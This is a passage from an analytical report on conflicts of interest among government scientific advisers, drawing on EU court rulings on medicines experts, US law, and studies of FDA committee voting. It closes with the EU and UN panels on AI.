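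Whoever defines a conflict can decide which experts remain. Barring advisers who hold agency grants mostly removes academics, while barring those who consult for companies would remove a different group. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scott Pruitt Deals Yet Another Blow to Independent Science Advice* accused people in the regulated industries of using "balance" to reverse the meaning of a conflict at the EPA. The UCS is an advocacy group, but GAO's figures show that the agency did use balance to justify a large cut in academics.

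To tell an honest rule from a pretext, it helps to know whether the official applied the rule to comparable interests, such as agency grants, company salaries and expert-witness fees from people suing the companies, and whether anyone examined the members individually before dismissing them. The successors' ties matter most. Kennedy's explanation would be more convincing if his appointees declared fewer ties than the people they replaced, on the same form and over the same period. The CDC already has a public database for this comparison, with the disclosures of 30 current and former members.

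It would also help to know who chose the successors and whether career staff recommended them. A change in the committee's advice is weaker evidence, because a genuinely more independent panel might also reach different conclusions. The change is stronger evidence if the official promised those conclusions in advance and picked people who already held them.

By these tests, the 2017 directive looks more like an attempt to change the advice than a neutral ethics rule, mainly because of whom it exempted and how the EPA later explained it. In its favor, it was public, applied to every EPA committee and let members stay if they gave up their grants. The dismissal of the vaccine committee is harder to defend as a conflict measure, because it removed members whether or not they had ties. Regan also dismissed whole panels, but he at least had a specific fault in their selection to correct.

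The pesticide panel's rules offer a better safeguard than a ban on dismissals, which could leave an agency unable to remove a member with a serious conflict. The EPA's administrator can remove all seven members but has to choose their successors from names that two scientific bodies put forward, and so has much less to gain from removing members for their opinions.

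## What courts, auditors and ombudsmen do when the rules fail

An adviser with a conflict of interest sometimes takes part anyway, because officials missed the conflict or their rules allowed it. In the European Union, a company that loses a decision can ask the courts to annul it without proving that the adviser was biased. US law concentrates on punishing the adviser, and the decision usually stands. Auditors and ombudsmen can investigate more widely than courts, but they can only recommend changes.

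### The experts who reviewed Hopveus

The French company D & A Pharma developed Hopveus to treat alcohol dependence. In October 2019 the human medicines committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) advised against authorising it. The company asked for a re-examination and wanted the committee to consult its standing advisory group on psychiatry. The committee convened an ad hoc group of experts instead and gave a second negative opinion in April 2020. The European Commission refused authorisation that July.

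D & A Pharma objected to two members of the ad hoc group, known in the case as Experts A and B. Expert A advised the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen on individual products. Expert B was a principal investigator (a doctor with lead responsibility for a trial) in the European late-stage trial of AD 04. Adial Pharmaceuticals was developing that drug, also for alcohol dependence.

The agency thought its rules allowed both experts to take part. Under the 2016 policy, a principal investigator who joined an expert group had to miss only the final deliberations and vote on the "relevant" product. The restrictions for rival products applied to chairs, lead assessors and formal peer reviewers, and only if a product had one or two rivals.

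The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed the company's case in 2022. It reasoned that the group had reached its conclusions collectively, that neither expert had led it, and that the company could not point to any biased statement. It also found that the two drugs did not compete, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for people who wanted to stop.

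The higher court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, rejected this reasoning in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (14 March 2024). The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people and companies to impartial treatment by EU bodies, and the Court distinguishes two kinds of impartiality. Subjective impartiality means that nobody involved is personally biased, while objective impartiality means that the body also offers "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt" about possible bias, however the people involved actually behaved. D & A Pharma had complained about a lack of objective impartiality, so the General Court was wrong to ask for evidence of bias. The company could hardly have found any, since the group's discussions were confidential.

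The ad hoc group only advised a committee, which in turn only advised the Commission. In paragraph 76 of the judgment, the court explains why a group member's conflict of interest can still taint the final decision. The group's opinion may determine the agency's opinion and, through it, the Commission's decision, and each member may have considerable influence on the group. Issuing the opinion collectively does not solve the problem, because the member with the conflict has already contributed to the discussion. In a 2019 case, the person with the conflict had led the assessment. The 2024 ruling extended the principle to ordinary members of an expert group.

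On competition, the Court said the General Court should have asked whether doctors might see the two drugs as alternatives. A patient might move from cutting down to abstaining, or back again, and change drugs as a result. A company can gain a lot when a regulator refuses a rival's product, so neither an investigator in a drug's industry-sponsored trial nor a current consultant on that drug may help to review a rival drug.

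This is a strict rule, but the judgment decided less about the two experts than the Court's press release, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), suggests. The press release states that a member of the group had a conflict of interest. The judges found that the General Court had misread the rules, but did not finally decide whether AD 04 and Hopveus were rivals. They instead annulled the Commission's refusal because the agency had broken a promise in its published guidelines to consult a standing advisory group when an applicant made a timely and reasoned request. They also declined to order the agency to convene the psychiatry group with its 2019 members, because EU courts can annul a decision but cannot tell an agency how to replace it.

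### A hospital that also makes medicines

The Court had taken a more lenient view of experts' employers nine months earlier. Pharma Mar, a Spanish company, wanted to sell Aplidin for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The Commission refused in July 2018, after the agency consulted a group of 11 experts and two patient representatives. Two of the experts worked for a university institute linked to a university hospital, which controlled a cell therapy centre that counted as a drug company. One chaired the meeting, and the other had declared work on rival products.

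The General Court annulled the refusal in 2020, partly because the court treated the whole hospital as a drug company. The Commission and the agency accepted the result and prepared to start again, but Germany and Estonia appealed because they were worried about losing their experts. Estonia's only university hospital, in Tartu, had 4,656 workers, of whom four made medicines. The Charité in Berlin had 20,900, of whom at most 100 worked in its commercial manufacturing units.

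In *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in favour of Germany and Estonia. It held that a university hospital does not count as a drug company just because it controls one, but that people who work for or collaborate with the manufacturing unit cannot advise the agency. It accepted that a shortage of specialists was a legitimate concern, especially for rare diseases, because university and hospital staff make up the largest part of the agency's network of experts. The Court sent the case back to the General Court without ruling on the second expert's rival products.

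The two judgments are largely consistent. An agency has broad discretion to set its own conflict rules and may consider how many experts it would lose. It does not have to exclude everyone whose employer has a commercial sideline. But a shortage of experts does not justify letting someone with a current stake in a rival product join the review, even as one member among many. The expert's own work matters more than the other activities of their institution.

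The agency then rewrote its policy. According to slides from EMA (2025), a current interest in one product now also restricts an expert's work on other products for the same condition, and a restricted expert can join neither the discussion nor the vote. The new test is easier to apply because officials no longer have to decide whether two drugs for alcohol dependence compete. The agency received 35 comments on the draft and made no major changes, according to EMA's *Revised rules on handling of competing interests published*.

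### Reviews that had to start again

The Hopveus ruling affected other medicines within days.

| Medicine | What officials did after the ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopveus, for alcohol dependence | The Commission returned the committee's opinion to the agency | The agency said it was taking steps to implement the judgment |
| Leqembi, for Alzheimer's disease | The agency annulled its expert group's advice and planned a new meeting | A delay; the Commission approved the drug in 2025 |
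| Translarna, for a muscular dystrophy | The agency convened a new expert group and repeated part of the assessment | The committee again advised against renewing the authorisation |
| Aplidin, for multiple myeloma | The Commission revoked its own refusal from 2018 | The agency again recommended refusal; the company withdrew |

The Leqembi experts had met on 11 March 2024, three days before the judgment. Pink Sheet's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024) reported that the drug's maker, Eisai, was due to address the committee on 19 March, but that the hearing did not take place. Eisai said the delay was procedural and unrelated to the drug itself, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Lecanemab deliberations regarding the Marketing Authorisation Application in the EU* (2024).

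In 2024, six years after refusing to authorise Pharma Mar's drug Aplidin, the European Commission revoked the refusal "to avoid any doubt" about impartiality. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 28.6.2024 revoking Decision C(2018) 4831 (final)* (2024), the Commission acknowledged that an expert who was helping to develop a rival product had taken part in the assessment, and that the agency's rules at the time had allowed it. The General Court then closed Pharma Mar's case because there was nothing left to decide, and ordered the Commission to pay the costs, according to European Biotechnology's *PharmaMar SA*.

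The company gained little else. After a fresh assessment, the agency again recommended refusal. Patients on Aplidin had lived only about a month longer without their disease getting worse, and severe side effects were more common. Pharma Mar withdrew its application in July 2025, seven years after the first refusal, citing a change in marketing strategy (EMA's *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Aplidin (plitidepsin)* (2025)). For Translarna, EMA (2024) reported that the committee had considered the new group's advice and still thought the evidence did not confirm that the drug worked.

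In both cases the agency reached the same conclusion through a new process. That is some reason to think the original advice was sound, although the agency reviewed much of the same evidence and may have been reluctant to change its position. Repeating the work took months or years, whereas leaving one expert out of the first meeting would have caused little trouble.

### American law and the adviser

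An adviser who breaks section 208, the US criminal statute on financial conflicts, can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the violation was wilful. The government can also seek a civil penalty. Prosecutors bring few such cases, and the defendants are usually regular officials rather than committee members. Lester Crawford, a former FDA commissioner, pleaded guilty in 2006 to a conflict of interest and to filing false financial reports. He and his wife had owned shares in companies the FDA regulated, including PepsiCo, while he led the agency's working group on obesity. He received probation and a fine of about $90,000.

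Prosecutors have good reasons to hesitate to charge an outside scientist who sat on a committee for two days. They would have to prove that she knew about the interest and that the matter had a direct and predictable effect on it. A conviction would also seem harsh if she had misunderstood a complicated exemption. But a penalty too severe to use does little to deter people. Without a conviction, the government also cannot use a related statute that lets the president or the head of an agency cancel a contract, licence or permit affected by a conflict of interest.

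US courts have occasionally gone further. In 1954 Adolphe Wenzell, an executive at the investment bank First Boston, gave the government unpaid, part-time advice on a power plant contract, although his bank was likely to arrange the financing. The government later cancelled the contract, and the power company sued for its costs. In *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court held the contract unenforceable under the statute that section 208 later replaced. As in the Hopveus case, nobody had to prove that the adviser was corrupt. But here the government used its own adviser's conflict to avoid paying, whereas D & A Pharma used one against the government.

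An American company in D & A Pharma's position would find it harder to win. Section 208 does not let private parties sue, so a company has to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, as the scientists who sued the EPA did. The company must first show that the agency has harmed it.

Tobacco companies failed at this step in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2016). They objected to three members of the FDA's tobacco committee who had consulted for makers of stop-smoking drugs and served as expert witnesses against the industry. The committee had reported in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. In 2014 a trial judge agreed that the members had conflicts, told the FDA to reconstitute the committee and barred it from using the report. An appeals court reversed the ruling two years later because the FDA had not yet restricted menthol, which made any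 harm to the companies too uncertain.

The tobacco case is only partly comparable to Hopveus, because the tobacco companies were challenging advice, while D & A Pharma was challenging a final refusal. The tobacco companies could have sued again if the FDA had adopted a rule based on the report. Even in such a suit, US judges must consider whether an error affected the outcome, and an agency with its own staff analysis could argue that one adviser's conflict had no effect. The Court of Justice did not require D & A Pharma to show that the outcome was affected.

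Plaintiffs have done better in suits over how an agency set up or ran a committee, as the cases over dismissed panels show, but winning may not change much. In 1994 a federal appeals court barred the government from using a report on the Alabama sturgeon, a rare fish, because the scientists who wrote it had met in violation of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Four years later the appeals court in Washington said judges should impose such a ban only as a last resort. Courts are more likely to order an agency to release documents or follow the procedure next time.

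### Investigators who can only recommend

Courts hear only the cases that somebody brings, so a conflict that no party objects to may never reach a judge, but auditors can look for one without waiting for a case. In *Management of Conflict of Interest in Selected EU Agencies* (2012), the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, examined the agencies for medicines, food safety, chemicals and aviation safety. It concluded that none of them managed conflicts adequately. The medicines and food agencies had the most developed rules, while the aviation agency had no conflict policy of its own. The auditors recommended screening candidates before appointing them, assessing declarations against clear criteria, and dealing with what people do after they leave.

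The auditors cannot punish an agency, but the European Parliament can embarrass one by refusing to approve its accounts. In May 2012, a few months before the audit came out, Parliament postponed approval of the 2010 accounts of the medicines, food and environment agencies, partly over conflicts of interest. It approved them in October. In their report on the agencies for 2021, the auditors looked at people who move to industry and pointed out that the EU's staff rules on later jobs do not cover outside experts or most board members.

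Audits also have limits. Auditors mostly check whether an agency has sensible rules and follows them. The medicines agency did relatively well in a 2012 audit, yet a later version of its policy still allowed the participation that the Court of Justice ruled out in 2024. The expert who took part in the Aplidin review had followed the rules, but the rules were too weak.

GAO plays a similar role in the United States. By GAO's own count, agencies carry out about three quarters of its recommendations within four years, but they can ignore important ones for much longer, as some did with its advice on representatives. GAO's influence comes mainly from Congress, which can hold a hearing or change the law.

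The European Ombudsman is more accessible than a court. Any EU citizen or resident can complain about poor administration by an EU body, even if it did not harm them personally. The Ombudsman can also open an inquiry on her own initiative, as her office did in 2014 with the Commission's expert groups. She can inspect documents and question officials. If she finds fault, she can recommend a remedy, and the institution has three months to reply. If it refuses, she can report to Parliament. She cannot annul a decision, remove an adviser or award damages, and she cannot examine facts that are or have been before a court.

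These powers suit special advisers fairly well. A company would have found it hard to challenge Jim Hagemann Snabe's appointment as AI envoy in court, because the appointment did not decide anything about a particular company. Campaign groups could still complain to the Ombudsman, but she cannot suspend an appointment while she investigates it.

### Whether AI companies could use the medicines rulings

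In September 2024 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wrote to the Commission about the scientific panel it was about to set up under the AI Act. The letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), cited paragraph 76 of the Hopveus judgment and predicted that AI providers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial. It also argued that officials cannot manage conflicts of interest and must eliminate them, and suggested that experts with conflicts could join the Act's separate advisory forum.

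The duty of objective impartiality applies beyond medicines, because the Charter binds the whole Commission, including the AI Office. A provider could challenge a decision addressed to it, such as a fine or the classification of its model as a systemic risk, by arguing that a panel member who advised on the decision had a stake in a competitor. If the panel's discussions were confidential, the provider would not have to show what the member said.

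"Successfully" is too confident, however, because paragraph 76 depends on the experts having a potentially decisive influence. The Commission relied on the agency's opinion when it refused to authorise Hopveus, and the experts took part in producing that opinion. The AI Office has technical staff and can investigate a model without the panel. If the panel only issued an alert and the AI Office then gathered its own evidence, the Commission could argue that the panel's advice had not shaped the decision. That argument would be much weaker if a panel member had tested the model and the Commission relied on the results.

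Much would also depend on the meaning of "rival". Many general-purpose AI models can do the same tasks, so a person who consults for one developer has a tie to a competitor of nearly all the others. A strict reading of the Hopveus ruling would keep that person out of almost every case about a particular model. The AI Act already bars panel members from working for providers, which removes the clearest examples, but research grants, shares and recent jobs are harder to classify. The Aplidin judgment helps the Commission here. If one department of a large university has a contract with an AI company, a researcher in another department should not automatically count as conflicted.

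The Court accepted that an agency may balance impartiality against the need for expertise if its restrictions are strong enough. Keeping a member away from one company's model, and from discussions of it, could be enough. The ICCL's claim that conflicts must be eliminated goes further than the Court did.

The threat of a lawsuit also gives the Commission a strong reason to exclude experts who might be too harsh on a company for a rival's benefit, but much less reason to exclude those who might be too lenient. D & A Pharma sued because it feared that experts with ties to other companies had treated it unfairly. An AI company has no reason to sue if a panel member with a stake in it persuades the Commission to leave its model alone. A competitor or a campaign group might object, but EU law generally lets people challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if it concerns them directly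 and individually, which is a hard test to meet. If the Commission took no formal decision, they might have nothing to challenge.

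## Whether industry ties change the advice given

In the Hopveus case, the Court of Justice did not need to determine whether a tie to a rival company had changed anyone's advice. Researchers have looked for such changes mainly in the votes of FDA advisory committees, because meeting transcripts record how members voted and which ties officials announced. The results are mixed. The clearest sign of bias is among members who have a tie to the sponsor (the company whose product is under review) but not to any of its competitors.

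### Votes on the FDA's drug committees

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006), an early study from Public Citizen, examined 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of them, at least one member or voting consultant had declared a financial tie. Only 76 meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a product. The study used one question from each, giving priority to questions about approving or withdrawing a drug.

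They then compared members who had ties to those who did not, within the same meeting. They left out 34 meetings with unanimous votes, which cannot show a difference, and meetings where nobody had the relevant tie. The relative risk in the table is the share of members with ties who voted for the drug, divided by the share of other members who did. A relative risk of 1.20 could mean, for example, that 60 per cent of members with ties voted for the drug, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

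| Company the member had a tie to | Meetings compared | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Effect on the drug's margin of removing these members' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 11 | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | Worse at 14 meetings, better at 7, unchanged at 1 |
| Competitor | 18 | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | Worse at 27, better at 5, unchanged at 3 |
| Either | 23 | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | Worse at 31, better at 8, unchanged at 4 |

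In the last column, the researchers recounted the votes without the members who had ties. The drug's margin usually shrank, but no recount changed the outcome of a meeting.

Neither half of that result is strong evidence. Up to half of the votes were unanimously in favour of the drug, and removing three supporters from a 12–0 vote cuts the margin to nine even if their ties had no effect on them. The recount also leaves everyone else's vote unchanged, so it would miss the influence of a member who had persuaded colleagues during the discussion.

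Surprisingly, members with ties to a competitor were more likely to vote for the sponsor's drug, apparently against their own interest. Lurie and colleagues suggested that members with any industry tie might generally view industry favourably. They also thought the FDA might have screened out the stronger sponsor ties, and acknowledged that 11 meetings were too few to test the remaining sponsor ties reliably.

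The FDA interpreted the same numbers as evidence against bias, because members had not voted for the companies that paid them. It then commissioned a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which covered 310 meetings about drugs, biological products and medical devices, up to early 2008. The study found no evidence that having a financial interest made members more likely to vote in its favour.

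The FDA was right that voting for a rival's product is a strange way to favour a client. But its interpretation assumes that competitors always lose from an approval, and a company developing a similar drug may welcome the precedent. The larger study also had limited evidence about sponsors, since members disclosed only 212 ties to them, compared with 695 to competitors. Most of the consulting ties were worth $10,000 or less, so the study provides little evidence about large fees.

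Ties may matter more at particular meetings than on average. In 2005 an FDA committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had consulted for the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without ties. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market. Lurie and his colleagues' conclusion about unchanged outcomes does not cover this meeting, because it fell outside the period they studied and the FDA had classified it as a general meeting.

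### Ties to one company or to several

Genevieve Kanter, then publishing as Pham-Kanter, analysed a far larger set of votes in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014). It covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members whose only ties were to the sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

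She reported the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote among members who have a given tie with the odds among members who have none. The odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. The last column of the table converts her ratios into percentages by assuming that 60 per cent of members without ties vote for the sponsor, which is an invented figure.

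| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Illustrative share voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

Ties to several companies seem to matter less than ties to the sponsor alone, possibly because a consultant with several clients depends less on any one of them, and a vote that pleases the sponsor may annoy another client.

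This contrast is uncertain, however. Judging by the reported significance levels, the true odds ratio for mixed ties could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.75, a range that includes 1.49. The study did not find bias among members with mixed ties, but it did not rule it out. The figure for advisory boards is also imprecise, plausibly anywhere from about 1.6 to 15, though even the low end suggests some bias. Kanter told Relias Media that advisory board seats and ownership stakes had the strongest links to biased voting, and that people with these ties had the most to gain.

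Cooper and Golec (2019) were more sceptical that money affects votes on drug approval. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and voting for approval. With a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Personal characteristics such as expertise predicted votes better than financial ties did.

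Cooper and Golec also found that after the 2007 law capped waivers, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and votes for approval rose, the opposite of what many supporters of strict rules would expect. The rise may have had other causes, because the FDA also switched from sequential to simultaneous voting in 2007. The loss of expertise is a more direct result of excluding people, and a serious drawback if it is as large as they found.

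The best evidence of bias comes from Kanter's newer work, which she presented in January 2026 and which is summarised in the American Economic Association's *Expertise, Regulatory Incentives, and Oversight in Health Care* (2026). She used 21 years of meetings and relied on the timing of industry ties. A specialist might consult for a company one year and not another, while the FDA schedules its drug reviews for unrelated reasons. If the specialist votes more favourably when the tie and the review coincide, a lifelong sympathy for industry cannot explain the difference.

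Members with ties to the sponsor were 15 percentage points more likely to vote in the sponsor's favor than members with no ties. Members with ties to competitors voted no differently from those with no ties. This conflicts with the 2006 study's odd result about competitors. Kanter's evidence is better, because the earlier comparison depended on 18 meetings.

Kanter found that the bias was concentrated in votes on questions other than approval, such as the safety of drugs already on sale. This could help explain why Cooper and Golec found so little bias in approval votes, and it fits the 2005 painkiller meeting. When a vote concerns the safety of a drug already on sale, the sponsor has sales to lose, and a member who has recommended the drug for years may have a reputation to protect.

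### People who testify

Financial ties have a stronger link to public speakers' testimony than to committee members' votes. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies of meetings between 1997 and 2022. The evidence on members' votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant link. But speakers with financial ties were consistently more likely to testify in favour of the product, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1.

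These ratios make the practical difference sound larger than it is, because most speakers support approval anyway. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* describes a newer study in which 82 per cent of speakers supported approval, and those who disclosed a conflict were 11 per cent more likely to do so than those who did not. If 80 per cent of speakers without ties backed a drug, an 11 per cent increase would mean about 89 per cent of those with ties did, which gives an odds ratio of about 2. Much of the pattern probably also reflects which patients and doctors the companies invited.

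### What the vote studies can miss

The same selection problem affects the studies of members. A company may hire a cardiologist as a consultant because she already thinks its drug works, in which case she would have voted for it without the fee. Kanter's use of timing removes the effect of attitudes that stay the same throughout a career, but it helps less if the cardiologist became enthusiastic about the drug in the year the company hired her.

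The studies can also miss bias because the FDA excludes the members whose ties worry it most. The votes studied come only from members whose ties officials judged acceptable or allowed under a waiver, so they cannot show how the excluded members would have voted. If a study finds little bias, that may be partly because the conflict rules worked.

Some members counted as having no ties may have them. Hayes, in *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, cites an analysis of 385 meetings with few current conflicts, 27 per cent of which had at least one voting member with a past tie. Patient and consumer representatives may also belong to advocacy groups that drug companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) set out to measure these links in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. The declarations also don't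 include the payments after service that Piller found. If the comparison group contains people with undeclared ties, the measured effect of declared ties will usually be too small.

Committee members also exert influence before they vote, when they question the company, frame the issues and argue with each other. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, modelled FDA meetings from 2007 to 2020 and estimated that cutting the time for discussion would usually make recommendations much less accurate. If discussion changes minds that much, a member with an industry tie could affect the result through colleagues' votes as well as her own.

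Canen and Iaryczower found that the FDA followed its committees' advice fully 84 per cent of the time and partly another 10 per cent. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, reports that when the agency and its advisers disagreed, the agency was more often the one favouring approval. A few extra yes votes may therefore make little difference to a drug the agency already wants to approve, but they could help the agency defend its decision against criticism.

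Most of these votes have no known right answer, which is the hardest limitation to overcome. In the laboratory experiments on disclosure, researchers could check the advice by counting the coins in the jar. On a drug committee, a member with industry ties who votes yes more often than her colleagues may be biased, or she may know something about the drug that they do not. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) uses FDA votes to estimate skill and bias separately, but it relies on a statistical model to infer both. A fairer test would need some later measure of who was right.

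### Expertise and bias in research grants

Research funding offers such a measure, because later citations give some indication of how good the work was. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied how committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) judge grant applications. Li found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The detailed figures here come from a 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*.

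Li collected almost 100,000 applications and treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She measured each application's quality by the citations the related research later received. She could do this even for rejected applications, because scientists often apply with nearly finished work and publish it anyway. To keep the grant from affecting the measure, she counted only articles that appeared soon after the review.

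Li then had to separate the effect of having a close reviewer from the effect of being a good scientist whom many reviewers cite. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

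Expertise and bias leave different traces in such data. A better-informed reviewer should help strong applications and hurt weak ones. A reviewer who simply likes her own field should help both. Li found both effects:

- Each extra permanent member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality.
- Committees were over 50 per cent better at telling strong applications from weak ones when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area.

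On balance, reviewers' expertise improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. In Li's draft, treating applicants close to the reviewers as if they were unrelated would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 per cent. In the published article, Li concludes cautiously that the benefits "weakly dominate" the costs. Li also warned that favouring familiar fields could put off newcomers, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

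In her theoretical model, a moderate bias need not ruin advice. A reviewer who gains from funding their own field will recommend projects that fall slightly below the committee's standard. The committee knows this, but still does better by following the recommendation than by ignoring it. If the reviewer's gain is too large, the recommendation no longer separates good projects from bad ones, and the committee stops relying on it.

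The result does not apply directly to industry ties. Li's reviewers were close to an applicant because they worked on the same science, so their closeness and their expertise were almost the same thing. A cardiologist may learn a lot from running a company's trial, but she learns nothing from the fee, and a colleague who studied similar drugs with public money might know nearly as much without one. The trade-off for industry ties is therefore probably less favourable than the one Li measured, except where the important knowledge exists only inside companies.

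### The trade-off in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how the number of members with ties can matter. Five advisers each estimate a quantity, such as how many patients in 10,000 will suffer a side effect, and the panel averages their estimates. An independent member's estimates are unbiased and have a variance of 100, which means a typical error of 10. A member with a tie knows more, so her estimates have a variance of only 36, or a typical random error of 6, but they are also biased by 5 in the company's favour. The members' random errors are independent of one another.

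The expected squared error of the panel is its average bias squared, plus the variance of its average. With *k* tied members:

- The average bias is 5*k* ÷ 5 = *k*.
- The variance of the average is [100(5 − *k*) + 36*k*] ÷ 25 = 20 − 2.56*k*.
- The expected squared error is therefore *k*² + 20 − 2.56*k*.

| Members with ties | Average bias squared | Variance of the average | Expected squared error |
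|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 17.44 | 18.44 |
| 2 | 4 | 14.88 | 18.88 |
| 3 | 9 | 12.32 | 21.32 |
| 4 | 16 | 9.76 | 25.76 |
| 5 | 25 | 7.20 | 32.20 |

The panel does best with one tied member and almost as well with two, but with three it does worse than with none. Each tied member reduces the variance by 2.56, but the error from bias grows by more with each one added because they are all biased in the same direction, whereas independent members' errors partly cancel out.

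This can mislead an official who judges candidates one at a time. A single tied member has an expected squared error of 5² + 36 = 61, compared with 100 for an independent member, so she looks like the better choice for every seat. But a panel of five tied members would have an expected squared error of 32.2, far higher than that of a panel of five independent members.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the bias were more than 8 instead of 5, even one tied member would make the panel worse. If the regulator could find five independent people with the same knowledge as the tied ones, the error would fall to 7.2. A longer search for independent experts may therefore reduce the error more than any limit on the number of tied members.

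### Shared errors, persuasive members and chairs

Real advisers' errors are rarely independent. If all five members rely on the same flawed company trial, they share an error that averaging cannot remove. This makes every panel in the table worse by the same amount, so having one tied member is still best. If only the tied members share an error, for example from attending the same company briefings, a second tied member is less useful. With a correlation of 0.5 between the tied members' random errors, the error of a panel with two of them rises from 18.88 to 20.32, slightly worse than that of a panel with none.

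A persuasive member of a five-person panel carries more than one fifth of the weight in the result. Suppose one member has industry ties and her estimate gets half the total weight, while the other four share the rest equally. Her bias then contributes 2.5² = 6.25, and the variance is 0.5² × 36 + 4 × 0.125² × 100 = 15.25. The total is 21.5, which is worse than for a panel with no tied members and equal weights.

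In this example, giving the member with industry ties a little extra influence would help, because she knows more than the others. The panel does best when she has about 29 per cent of the weight, and it still beats the all-independent panel until she has about 45 per cent. Giving half of the weight to one of five independent members would be worse than giving it to her, with an error of 31.25. So a regulator should worry about any member who dominates, whether or not she has industry ties.

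Members who vote in turn can also influence those who vote after them. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord model FDA panels in which some members rely only on their own judgment and others also consider earlier votes. When members voted in turn, a respected member with an industry tie could have swayed several others by voting early. Simultaneous voting prevents this, but she might still sway them by speaking first in the discussion.

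A chair can do more harm than a persuasive member, because she may decide which questions the panel discusses and how to summarise its views. Suppose the one tied member chairs the panel, and her choices shift each of the other four estimates by 1 in the company's favour. The average bias becomes (5 + 4) ÷ 5 = 1.8, and the total error rises to 3.24 + 17.44 = 20.68. So a small shift by a chair can cancel the value of her expertise, which supports the European Medicines Agency's stricter rules for chairs.

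The example relies on averaging, so it fits panels that estimate a risk or write a joint report better than it fits an 11–1 vote on a drug. In a majority vote, a member who is very wrong has no more effect than one who is slightly wrong, and a small bias matters only when the vote is close.

### Which ties the evidence counts against

The case for restricting exclusive ties to the sponsor is fairly strong. Kanter found bias among members with exclusive ties in 2014, and her 2026 study found it among members with sponsor ties using a method that handles selection better. Advisory board seats and ownership stakes deserve the strictest treatment. An agency that cannot exclude everyone with a sponsor tie should be most careful when reviewing products already on sale, although officials often focus on the approval decision.

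The 2014 study suggests that mixed ties are less dangerous than exclusive ones, but its estimate is too imprecise to treat them as harmless, so it would be unwise to let an adviser escape a restriction by taking a second client. A regulator could ask what share of her outside income comes from the sponsor, which would reveal more than the number of companies she works for.

Kanter's newer results support a more lenient rule for members whose only ties are to competitors. She argues that they can supply similar expertise without bias towards the sponsor. This conflicts with the Hopveus judgment, in which the Court of Justice treated a current stake in a rival product as a reason to keep an expert out. They differ partly because Kanter measured average votes, while the Court wanted to remove legitimate doubt in a particular case. Even if competitor ties have no effect on average, a few members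 could still vote against a rival when only two products share a market.

Lurie's team and the FDA's contractor found no link between the share of members with ties and the outcome of meetings, but Kanter found that a larger share of members with sponsor ties made a favourable majority more likely. Her finding deserves more weight because she tried to isolate changes in the share that were unrelated to the drug's merits.

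The evidence supports keeping sponsor-tied members to a small minority and appointing a chair without such ties. No study has identified a safe number of sponsor-tied members, and the best number in the example would change with different assumptions. There is less support for a complete ban on industry ties, particularly in a field with few independent experts. Canen and Iaryczower estimated that replacing existing FDA committee members with government scientists or researchers from leading institutions would not consistently improve recommendations. An agency that wants to exclude more people should first check who would replace them.

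## The European Union and United Nations panels on AI

The European Union and the United Nations each appointed a scientific panel on AI in 2026, with different rules about industry ties. The European Commission barred anyone who works for an AI provider and published its experts' declarations of interests. The UN accepted people from the private sector, and its panel's first report contained no declarations. Part of the reason for the difference is that the EU panel helps enforce AI law against particular companies, while the UN panel reports to governments on the evidence about AI.

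### What the EU panel can do

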